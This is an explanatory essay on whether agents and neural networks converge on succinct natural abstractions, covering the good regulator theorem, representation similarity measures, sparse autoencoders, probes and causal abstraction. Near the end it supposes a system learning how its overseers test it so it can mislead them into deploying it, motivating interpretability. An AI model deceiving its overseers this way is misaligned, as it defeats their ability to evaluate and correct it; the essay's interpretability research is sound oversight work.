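These percentages are 13 of 52 answers correct before and 24 of 52 after. The sample is small, and the later puzzles may have been easier. No comparison group of grandmasters studied random AlphaZero positions, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, then people can grasp these abstractions but had not yet found them. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to the square e3. AlphaZero's line first moves it to g5, which provokes a pawn advance, and then retreats it to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, which can make a queen sacrifice work several moves later. Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses, but AlphaZero uses the idea in a new way. Schut and colleagues suspect that much of the difference comes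 from which concepts AlphaZero treats as relevant in a position. For example, it gives less weight than people do to the material value of the pieces.

But this conclusion applies only to the concepts that passed the filters. Some of the rejected vectors may apply to just one position, and others may represent useful knowledge that is hard to teach. The method also can't show that actionable knowledge is always succinct, because it defines a concept as useful information with everything irrelevant removed and then searches for vectors that are mostly zeros. It would have missed useful knowledge that takes a long description.

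Even the concepts that passed have no short description in words. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), describes one roughly as maneuvering pieces across the whole board, but notes that such labels oversimplify. The concept has a compact description in terms of AlphaZero's internal representations, and a grandmaster may learn it from a few examples. Testing whether it is natural in Wentworth's sense would require looking for it in other systems that learned chess independently.

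### The good regulator theorem

The main arguments for "actionable implies succinct" start from the idea that an agent can't act well without a model of its surroundings. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby stated this idea in the title of a 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

In Conant and Ashby's setup, a regulator sees the state S of a system and chooses a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. A good regulator makes the entropy H(Z) as low as possible. If a regulator sometimes gives different responses in the same state, and these lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome is more common overall. So in each state, all of a good regulator's responses must lead to the same outcome, and it can keep just one of them without changing the entropy. The response is then a function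 of the state, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

The weakness is that the function can be constant. A guard who wants a vault's contents to stay the same can keep the door locked every day without knowing anything about what is happening outside. Low entropy also isn't always desirable. The temperature in a greenhouse is very predictable once the heating has failed for good and all the plants have frozen.

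Wentworth proposed a repair in a 2021 post called *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*. The regulator now sees only some evidence X about the state. It has to store a summary M of this evidence before it learns which task it faces, and its aim is to get the highest expected payoff. The range of tasks must be rich enough that whenever two pieces of evidence, x and x′, imply different probabilities for the state, there is a task in which they call for different responses. The smallest summary that allows the best performance on every task then satisfies

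M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S|x) = P(S|x′).

To see why, suppose the regulator stored the same summary for two pieces of evidence that imply different probabilities for the state. It would respond the same way to both, and so do worse than it could have in a task where they call for different responses. But if the probabilities are the same, no task requires the regulator to tell the evidence apart. The summary therefore contains exactly what the evidence reveals about the state, which is a much better reason to call it a model.

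This model doesn't have to be short. Suppose the state consists of 1,000 coin flips, the regulator sees all of them, and it might later have to bet on any one. The smallest sufficient summary then takes 1,000 bits. Like the theorem about natural latents, this theorem doesn't account for how the information is encoded.

### Agents that adapt to changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves, under different assumptions, that an agent's decisions can reveal how its environment works. The paper models the environment as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and probabilities for each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision, which affects its payoff but not the environment. The payoff function is known, and the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities.

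The demanding assumption is that the agent still chooses well after any local intervention, which changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, such as switching off a sprinkler. The agent must also choose well under every random mixture of these interventions, though it may know which one it faces. If it always makes the best decision, its decisions determine the arrows and probabilities for all the variables that influence the payoff, in almost all such environments.

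The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. For example, suppose an agent earns $1 for correctly predicting whether the pavement will be wet. When the sprinkler is off, the pavement is wet with probability p, which we don't know. We tell the agent that somebody will switch off the sprinkler with probability q, and will otherwise hose down the pavement. The chance of a wet pavement is then

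pq + (1 − q).

If the agent switches from "wet" to "dry" when q reaches 0.625, the two must be equally likely at that point, so p is 0.2. We can repeat the procedure with the sprinkler on to find the sprinkler's effect. The full proof extends this idea to networks of any finite size.

An only nearly optimal agent reveals an approximate network, which may lack some of the weaker causal links. Richens and Everitt also show the converse, that a good causal model is enough to adapt well. They expect the result to extend to decisions that affect the environment, but didn't prove it.

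The theorem takes the variables as given, so it doesn't show that an agent will divide the world into natural abstractions. It also doesn't limit the length of the model. A network of 100 yes-or-no variables needs 800 probabilities if each variable has three direct causes, but about 1.3 × 10³⁰ if each depends on all the ones before it. A short model is possible only because the world has few direct connections, and an equally robust agent in a world with more of them would need a longer model.

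### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that acts over many steps. The environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. Each goal is either a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

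To see how the agent's choices reveal these probabilities, suppose a vacuum gets over a doorsill on 30% of its attempts. Someone asks it to choose a goal for its next 100 attempts, either to succeed at most r times or to succeed more than r times. The vacuum can't change its chance of success, so it should choose the more likely goal. For small r, it chooses "more than r". An optimal vacuum switches to "at most r" at r = 30, so an observer can infer that its chance of success is about 30%.

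For an action that leads from one state to another with probability P, the error of the observer's estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n is 101, and 0.007 when n is 10,001. In a test environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues found that the average error shrank similarly as agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

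An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal. They also acknowledge that their main theorem shows only that an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. A giant table with a separate answer for every goal would also satisfy the theorem.

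The description the observer recovers is also long. It lists every transition probability between detailed states, which takes 1,900 independent numbers in the test environment. Agents that handle longer goals must encode these numbers more precisely. This agrees with Grimm and colleagues' result that more varied goals leave an agent less freedom to simplify its model.

### From a short world to a short policy

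We get a better argument for short descriptions by reasoning from the world to the agent. A short planning program can work out the best actions from a model and a goal, given enough time. The shortest description of some optimal policy is therefore at most about as long as the three together:

K(policy) ≤ K(model) + K(goal) + K(planner).

If the world has a short description in natural terms, so does an optimal policy for any goal that is easy to state, even when an agent stores the policy as a huge table. The policy can be described by combining a model of the world, the goal, and a planner. For a chess tablebase, the model is the rules of chess and the planner is a program that works backwards from checkmate.

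This argument has two gaps. It doesn't account for running time, so the short description may be useless to an agent that has to act soon. The world also may not have a short description. For example, a complete model of the two embassies has to include the contents of their pad, because they determine what each encrypted message means.

### Limited memory and bandwidth

Real agents have limited memory and can read and communicate only so fast. An agent that faces more situations than it could store separately has to rely on regularities, and natural abstractions are the obvious candidates. In an interview with AXRP, John Wentworth says one would expect evolution and machine learning to favor systems that use resources efficiently. He hopes to show that the internal organization of such systems reflects the natural abstractions in their environment, but says researchers don't yet have a good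 definition of what it means for a system to be divided into modules.

If an agent chooses one of k actions, at most log₂ k bits of what it knows can affect the choice. A chess player with 32 legal moves needs only 5 bits from the tablebase, such as "move the rook to h5". **For any single decision, the part of the agent's knowledge that matters has a short description.** But that description applies only to one goal and one position. Storing the best moves for 424 trillion positions at 5 bits each would take even more space than the tablebase.

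Much human knowledge is succinct, probably because speech conveys information slowly. It carries roughly 40 bits a second, so an hour's lesson contains about 144,000 bits. In that time a teacher could explain how to generate the tablebase, but reading it out would take more than 100,000 years. Knowledge that takes too long to explain tends to be lost when its owner dies, unless someone can learn it by watching.

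These limits are much looser for computers. A single large hard drive can hold the whole tablebase, a cable that carries 10 billion bits a second can transfer it in about four hours, and the computer doesn't have to read all of it to choose a move. Even when memory is scarce, an agent may discard whatever its current goal doesn't require, or use an efficient code that matches no concept people have. When time is scarcer than memory, looking up an answer in a long table can be more useful than computing it from a short rule.

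## Do trained networks arrive at the same abstractions?

An inspector examining a robot vacuum's network has to know what to look for. If separately trained networks develop the same abstractions, he can study one network thoroughly and use what he learns to interpret the others. Otherwise, a network could encode a great deal of information about people without containing anything he would recognize. Wentworth's hypothesis implies that networks will develop the same abstractions, and researchers have now compared enough networks to test parts of it.

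### Comparing two networks

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its activations at some layer, which researchers call the network's representation of the input. Comparing two networks' lists number by number is meaningless because the networks may differ in size and their neurons have no common order. Instead, researchers usually give both networks the same inputs and check whether inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other.

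Nearest-neighbor overlap looks only at which inputs are close together. For each of n inputs, let N_X(i) be the k inputs closest to input i in one network, and N_Y(i) the k closest in the other. The score is the average share of neighbors in common:

(1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, also depends on how far apart the inputs are. Put each network's activations in a table with a row for every input and a column for every neuron, and subtract each column's average. If X and Y are the resulting tables, then

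CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. If each network has only one neuron, it is the square of the ordinary correlation.

The two scores can disagree completely. Suppose three networks with one neuron each respond to six words as follows, and let k be 1:

| Network | cat | dog | car | truck | rose | tulip | Overlap with A | CKA with A |
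|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 5 | 15 | 16 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.84 |

Network B has the same pairs of neighbors as A but puts the pairs in a different order. Network C keeps A's order, but four of the six words have a different nearest neighbor.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of the things outside. On this view, photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and networks that learn from either should come to represent that world.

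Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by nearest-neighbor overlap on photographs of places. The models that could solve more of a standard set of visual tasks were more alike. The researchers then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

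Huh and colleagues suggested three causes of convergence between networks' representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, which resembles Grimm and colleagues' result about agents with many goals. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and training may favor simple ones. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that different sensors limit convergence, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its color.

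### Agreement by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that bigger networks can get higher scores without any real agreement. One cause is the number of neurons. If two networks with d neurons each produce only independent random noise for n inputs, their CKA is about d/(n + d). This is 0.5 when there are as many neurons as inputs, and about 0.89 when there are eight times as many, the highest ratio in the picture and caption comparison. The overlap expected by chance between two sets of k nearest neighbors is only k/(n − 1), however many neurons there are. For ten neighbors among 1,024 inputs, that is about 1%.

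Having more layers can also inflate the reported score. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they often try every pair and report the best score. For networks with 24 and 32 layers, this is the best of 768 scores, some of which will be high by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling one network's inputs, so that a picture of a cat might go with a caption about a bridge. They repeat the comparison, including the search for the best layers, many times and find the threshold c that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A raw score T then becomes (T − c)/(1 − c), or zero if T is below c. For example, a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20.

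Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using 1,024 pictures and captions. CKA's correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while that of nearest-neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that capable models come to agree on which inputs are neighbors but not on the distances between them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise describes the link between ability and similarity as limited to the overlap score.

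*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison mixes two differences. Nearest-neighbor overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global score that ignores distances. For each network, it joins all the inputs into a tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts the links that two networks' trees share. In the example with six words, A and B share three of the five links, and A and C share all five.

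All 204 pairs of models had more links in common than chance would explain, and the tree scores ranked the pairs almost exactly as the neighbor scores did (the rank correlation was 0.968). So the agreement is not only local. You and colleagues then gave a shared link or neighbor full credit only if both networks assigned it the same relative distance. If the distances differ by a factor r, the credit is

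e^(−|ln r|/τ),

so a smaller τ is stricter. For distances that differ by 10%, the credit is 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and almost nothing when τ is 0.01. At these three settings, the neighbor score kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and the tree score kept nearly the same shares.

Some fall was inevitable, because the credit can only get smaller. The advantage of the more capable models also faded, which is more informative. But the distances are still related, since about 90% of the pairs had a neighbor score above chance even with τ at 0.0001.

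If these findings hold for the vacuum's network, the inspector can expect it to group situations much as other capable networks do. But the inspector could know that the network puts two situations close together without knowing which of their features it responds to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related philosophical objection that measures based on correlations can't solve the disjunction problem. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs whenever a cat is near, and also when a small dog is near at dusk. The correlations alone don't settle whether the pattern means "cat" and is sometimes wrong, or means "cat or small dog at dusk" and is always right.

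### Translation without a dictionary

A harder test is to translate one network's representations into another's without any examples of the same input in both. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for text embeddings, the lists of numbers that programs such as search engines use to find texts with related meanings.

Their method, vec2vec, learns to convert each model's embeddings into a common space, and from there into either model's format. It is trained on a million embeddings from each model, all of different texts. A second network learns to distinguish converted embeddings from genuine ones, while the converter learns to produce embeddings that the second network classifies as genuine. Training also requires that an embedding converted to the other format and back be nearly unchanged, and that conversion preserve the relationships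 between texts.

Jha and colleagues then converted the embeddings of new texts and checked whether the closest genuine embedding, among 8,192, belonged to the same text. By chance this would happen about 0.01% of the time. The training data consisted of encyclopedia passages and questions, so the tweets and medical records were unfamiliar kinds of text. These are five of the 20 directions they tested:

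| From | To | Encyclopedia text | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| Granite | GTE | 95% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR | E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| Stella | GTR | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| GTE | Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row is weaker evidence than the others, because GTE's and Stella's embeddings are so similar that the closest match was already correct for nearly every encyclopedia text without any conversion. In the other rows, the unconverted embeddings did no better than chance. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

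The success on familiar text is strong evidence of shared structure, since the converter had nothing else to use. It also shows that a translation can be practical to compute, which Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't guarantee. On the medical records, even 1% is about 80 times better than chance, but an inspector could not rely on it. Translation may also work worst in the unusual situations that worry him most.

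### Agreement about the question but not the answer

Networks might represent a problem in the same way and still solve it differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this on 800 problems, 200 each on school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday events. They used 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Most of the results come from comparing the 14 smaller models in pairs, 91 pairs in all.

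For each model, Usama and Chang found the first layer at which a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models encode problems similarly but reason about them differently. Some of the drop may instead come from differences in how the models begin their replies, which can occur even when they reach the same answer. The activations were taken at the last word of the problem, where the final layers prepare the first word of the reply.

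The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed. CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. These scores are not corrected for chance, and with a few thousand neurons and about 200 problems, even random noise would score above 0.9. The difference between the two scores is more credible, because nearest-neighbor overlap, which is much less sensitive to the number of neurons, was also higher on the hard problems (0.645 against 0.584).

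But the result depends on the subject. CKA was higher on hard problems by 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and 0.007 for everyday events, but lower by 0.122 in mathematics. These four differences average about 0.02, much less than the overall difference of 0.067, so the hard and easy groups may differ partly because they contain different mixes of subjects. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics is an exception because few methods give the right answer, so successful models must work alike.

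Surprisingly, untrained models, whose parameters are random, were more similar to one another than trained models were. Their average CKA was 0.864, compared with 0.612 after training, and their nearest-neighbor overlap was 0.592, compared with 0.435. Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity comes from the networks' shared design and that training makes them less alike. Two untrained networks probably both place problems with similar wording or length close together, which requires no knowledge of the world. Their similarity is real and would remain after the correction for chance, but it isn't evidence that they have learned the same abstractions. Untrained networks of the same type are therefore a better baseline than shuffled inputs.

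This objection is weaker against the comparisons of pictures with captions, because a picture of a bridge and the word "bridge" share no surface features. The objection also doesn't explain why the match improves as the models become more capable.

Usama and Chang also trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. It was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% achieved by always guessing the more common result. When they removed the relevant directions from the activations, between 1.5% and 5.5% of the answers changed, depending on the problems. So the models share some information about whether they will succeed, but it has little effect on their answers.

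### Splitting activations into features

All these scores treat a representation as a whole, whereas the proposal needs separate terms from which to build a description. The most popular way to look for them is the sparse autoencoder. It assumes that a network stores many more concepts than it has neurons, with each concept as a direction in the space of activations. Given activations x, the autoencoder calculates a long list of feature strengths f(x), most of them zero, and tries to rebuild x by adding up the features' directions in those proportions. A common version minimizes

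‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(x),

where x̂ is the rebuilt version and no strength can be negative. The second term is a penalty that keeps most features inactive. Researchers choose the number of features in advance, train the autoencoder on millions of activations, and label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

If a network had a definite vocabulary and this method found it, repeating the method should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random numbers at the start of training. Runs shared only 30% of their features when autoencoders with about 131,000 features were trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. Features were more consistent between runs for autoencoders with a penalty like the one above than for a newer type that keeps a fixed number of features active.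 Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

A sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary can find features that a smaller one misses, but its features often aren't basic units either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) moved features from large autoencoders into small ones. Some of these features improved the small autoencoder's reconstructions, so its dictionary had been incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the large autoencoders' features, and it split a feature for Einstein into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

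The penalty favors combined features whenever the dictionary has room for them, because they lower the total strength needed to describe an input. Suppose every input has one of three colors and one of three shapes, and the network represents each color and shape by a direction of length 1, all at right angles. With a dictionary of six features, a red circle is described as "red" plus "circle", with a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2. With nine features, one for each combination, it can be described by a single "red circle" feature with a strength of √2, or about 1.41.

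Specifying a color and a shape takes the same number of bits with either dictionary. Choosing one of nine combinations takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, and choosing a color and then a shape takes 2 × log₂ 3 = 3.17 bits. The dictionaries differ only in the bits needed to define their terms, and the dictionary of six needs fewer. **The level at which a sparse autoencoder describes a network therefore depends on the size of the dictionary and the form of the penalty, both of which researchers choose.** An inspector counting the terms in the vacuum's description of its owner would get different answers from different dictionaries.

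Paulo and Belrose's experiment used only one network, so the disagreement came from the method and doesn't show that networks have different abstractions. "Red", "circle" and "red circle" could all be natural abstractions, since the theory allows more than one level. But sparse autoencoders don't provide the definite vocabulary that the proposal needs.

### A theory of approximate agreement

Theory might show when to expect agreement. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) assumes that a network contains a model of how the world responds to actions, and that this model is a transducer, a machine with hidden states. At each step, a transducer in state s receives an action a, then produces an output o and moves to state s′ with probability κ(s′,o|s,a). Its interface consists of the probabilities of all possible outputs for every sequence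 of actions.

One machine reduces to another if merging some of its states gives the other machine's probabilities. Cifuentes allows each step a small error of at most δ in the probability of any event. He then asks whether all machines with nearly the same interface approximately reduce to a common one.

Transducers that implement the same interface don't, in general, share an abstraction. Cifuentes constructs a simple interface whose implementations have no common reduction, even if we allow an error of almost one half per step. So two networks could make exactly the same predictions using models that have no such reduction in common.

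The result is better for linear transducers, in which the state is a list of numbers, possibly negative, and each step is a linear operation. The smallest one can be found from a table with a row for every past u and a column for every future v, where each entry is the probability that u happens and then v. The smallest transducer has as many dimensions as the table has linearly independent rows. A fair coin needs one dimension, because each row is a multiple of the first. A coin from the drawer, which lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, needs two.

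Suppose this number is finite and another interface differs from the first by at most ε. Cifuentes proves that, for small enough ε, the smallest linear machine for the second interface reduces to the smallest one for the first with an error of at most 2Γε, where Γ depends only on the first interface. The theorem covers only the smallest machines, and there is no uniform bound for a network with a larger machine.

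The distance between interfaces is also strict, because it covers sequences of every length. If one model gives a coin a 90% chance of heads and another gives it 90.1%, their predictions for the next flip are nearly the same. But over a million flips their expected totals differ noticeably, and the distance between their predictions is about 0.9. Cifuentes says versions of the theorem hold for other distances.

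The last type is the predictive transducer, whose state contains no information about the future beyond what the observed history reveals. Rare events cause trouble for this type. Suppose one machine always flips a fair coin, and another does the same unless the first 20 flips are all heads, after which it always gives heads. Their interfaces differ by only about one in a million. But the second machine has a state in which heads is certain, while every state of the first gives heads half the time, so the error is one half. The example of the two hard drives that almost certainly contained nothing raised the same difficulty for natural latents.

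Cifuentes avoids this by requiring the predictions to be within ε after every possible history, however unlikely. If the first interface's states also differ from one another by more than 2ε, the second machine reduces to the first with an error of at most ε. Even the coin from the drawer fails the 2ε condition. Its predictive state depends on the number of heads minus the number of tails so far, so it has infinitely many states, some of them almost identical.

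The paper contains no experiments. Cifuentes cites earlier work that found predictive states in transformer activations, and suggests training networks on data from known linear transducers to see whether the same structure appears inside the networks.

### How much of this tests natural latents

A natural latent has to make two parts of the world independent and be recoverable from either part alone. Similarity scores don't directly test either condition, and they can be low even when two networks share a natural latent. Suppose each network uses 100 independent, equally important directions, of which one encodes the shared latent and the other 99 are unrelated across the networks. With plenty of inputs, CKA is about 1/100, although a linear probe could read the latent perfectly from either network. Scores can also be high when networks have learned no latent, as they were for the untrained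 models.

Comparing pictures with their captions comes closest to testing whether a latent can be recovered from either of two parts of the world. If a vision model groups the pictures in the same way that a language model groups the captions, something about the scenes must be recoverable from both. But nobody checked whether this shared information accounts for the whole relationship between a picture and its caption.

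Predictive transducers have the opposite gap. Their states make the future independent of the past, but you usually can't recover those states from the future. With the coin from the drawer, you can learn from later flips which coin it is, but not how many more heads than tails came up earlier.

A direct test could split many long documents in half. Researchers would look for a variable, such as the subject, that can be read from a network's activations on either half, and measure how much information the halves still share once that variable is known. They would then check whether a second network's activations determine the same variable. Measuring the remaining shared information is hard because estimating the mutual information between long texts requires a very good model of text.

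Nearly all the networks in these studies learned from photographs and texts that people made, so their abstractions may also match partly because people chose what to record. AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts without seeing a human game, which is better evidence that the world itself can produce matching abstractions, but chess is a small domain with fixed rules. A robot vacuum that learned only from its own bumps and wheel turns would be a harder test, and the inspector couldn't assume that its abstractions matched those of a language model.

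## Can one tell from the inside what a network can act on?

Flint wanted to look inside a system because its answers might be dishonest. He points out that a system must learn how its overseers train and test it before it can mislead them into deploying it. An inspector who could recognize this knowledge inside a network could therefore act before the network deceived anyone.

Suppose the inspector can record and change every activation in the robot vacuum's network, and he wants to know whether it can act on the fact that somebody is at home. Three tests give him increasingly strong evidence:

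1. A probe can read the fact from the activations.
2. A simple probe can read it after training on only a few examples.
3. Changing the activations that represent the fact changes what the vacuum does, as a change in the fact itself would.

### What a powerful probe can read

A probe learns from labeled examples, so it may compute much of its answer itself. If every input to a network produces different activations at some layer, that layer has lost no information about the input, and an unlimited probe could work out anything that the input determines. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with random parameters almost certainly keeps inputs distinct in this way, if we ignore rounding. So if the vacuum's camera images reveal that somebody is at home, a powerful enough probe could read this from an untrained network.

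In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this called a control task. They trained probes to identify the part of speech of each word in a sentence from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always have tag 17 and "house" tag 3. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorizing them.

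A probe with a hidden layer was about 97% accurate on the real parts of speech and about 93% on the random tags. A linear probe was equally accurate on the real parts of speech but only about 71% accurate on the random tags. The linear probe's success is better evidence about ELMo because it had less capacity to memorize. *Asking without Telling* (Michael, Botha and Tenney, 2020) similarly cautions that a powerful probe with enough data may do equally well on very different networks.

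### A number for "succinctly represented"

In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov suggested measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The number of bits rises when a probe makes more mistakes and when it needs more examples to learn from.

Suppose the sender and receiver both have a vacuum's activations at 1,000 moments, but only the sender knows whether anyone was at home at each of them. If both answers are equally common, the list of answers takes 1,000 bits without the activations. With them, the sender can transmit the first ten answers at 1 bit each, after which both people train the same probe on those ten. They use its predictions to encode the next block of answers, retrain the probe on everything sent so far, and continue. If there are K possible labels, t₁ labels in the first block, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe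 trained on the first i blocks gives to the labels in the next one, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | activations).

Here are invented results for two vacuums:

| Moments | Bits per answer, vacuum A | Bits per answer, vacuum B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1 | 1 |
| 11–40 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 41–100 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 101–400 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Total length | 115 bits | 322 bits |

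Vacuum A represents the fact much more succinctly than vacuum B, though comparing the probes' final performance would not show this, because they end up equally good. If the probes had started at their final rate of 0.08 bits per answer, the whole list would have taken 80 bits. A's probe took 35 bits more than that and B's took 242 more. These extra bits measure how much each probe had to learn, and they are the area under the learning curve that Finzi and colleagues use as a rough estimate of epiplexity.

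Unlike usable information, this score also counts the effort of learning to read the information. It is probably the closest anyone can come to measuring what the proposal means by "succinct" in a real network. But the inspector has to choose the property and the type of probe before calculating it. A low score also doesn't show that the vacuum uses the information. The network might represent the time of day clearly without this affecting where the vacuum goes.

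### Swapping a value between two runs

To find out what a network uses, researchers change its activations. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such changes show that a network implements a particular algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the network and H is the algorithm. L_i is the network after an intervention i, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's state into the values of the algorithm's variables. Applying i to the network and then translating the result with τ gives the same answer as applying ω(i) to the algorithm.

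One example is an algorithm that takes four bits. It checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, then outputs "yes" if the two checks agree. Suppose an inspector suspects that two neurons hold the result of the first check. He runs the network on 0, 1, 0, 0, and it outputs "no" because only the second pair matches. He then runs it on 1, 1, 0, 0, records the values of the two neurons, and copies them in while running the network on 0, 1, 0, 0 again. If he is right, the output should change to "yes". Researchers call this an interchange intervention.

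The result depends on how he divides the network into variables. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that also checks whether the first pair matches (D₁), but calculates the final answer (D₂) directly from all four bits. Changing D₁ alone has no effect on the output. But we can describe the same circuit with B₁, which equals D₁, and B₂, which records whether D₁ and D₂ agree. Changing B₁ while keeping B₂ fixed requires changing D₂ as well, so the output changes. In these variables, the circuit is identical to the original algorithm, and the first check seems to matter.

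### A map from any network to any algorithm

Interpretability researchers usually assume that a network represents each variable along particular directions in activation space, so they search only for linear maps between activations and variables. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the maps to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. Their theorem covers interventions whose values come from other runs, as in the example with the four bits.

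It makes five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, and every layer must keep all the information about the input. Every possible output must be reachable from some activations at each layer. The network must have enough neurons to arrange the algorithm's steps in order, and it must solve the task. The map can then work like an enormous lookup table that identifies the two inputs from the activations and, after the swap, selects activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm would give.

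In practice, the maps can succeed even when the network can't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested begins by working out the order in which the names appear. They tried to align it with Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models learned the task. But with flexible nonlinear maps, the interventions gave the algorithm's answer 100% of the time in models with random parameters.

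The largest model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map fitted the model almost perfectly both before and throughout training. Simpler maps worked only later, and the success of a linear map roughly followed the model's performance. This seems to favor linear maps, but the paper presents that as an intuition without formal justification.

Philosophers encountered a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. Some early accounts required only a mapping from physical states to computational states, and a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this was too permissive. The proposal faces the same problem, which also arises when someone can choose a programming language in which the complete works of Shakespeare take one bit. **An inspector who can choose the translation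 freely can find almost any short description in almost any network.** To prevent this, the inspector has to restrict the vocabulary before the test or count the length of the translation as part of the description.

Testing a map on new cases also helps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on some names and tested it on others, it failed. Geiger and colleagues argue that questions about implementation are best studied together with generalization and prediction. But generalization alone isn't conclusive, because in other experiments flexible maps worked well on test inputs that weren't in the training data.

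### Answers a model recognizes but never gives

A network can contain information that it doesn't use when answering. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Inside-Out* (2025) on three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each factual question, they had the model generate 1,000 answers and sorted them into correct and incorrect. They paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured knowledge as the proportion of pairs in which the correct answer received the higher score.

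Suppose a question has one correct answer and four incorrect ones. If the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than only two of the incorrect ones, its external knowledge is 0.5. If a linear probe on the model's activations ranks the correct answer above all four, its internal knowledge is 1. Gekhman and colleagues found that internal knowledge was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best measure based on the model's output probabilities. In some cases the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had to supply it.

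The probe was trained on labeled answers to other questions, so it may have added something to what the model knew. It also only had to recognize an answer someone had already written. Still, the information is actionable for a person with a probe and a list of possible answers, and much less so for the model when it answers normally.

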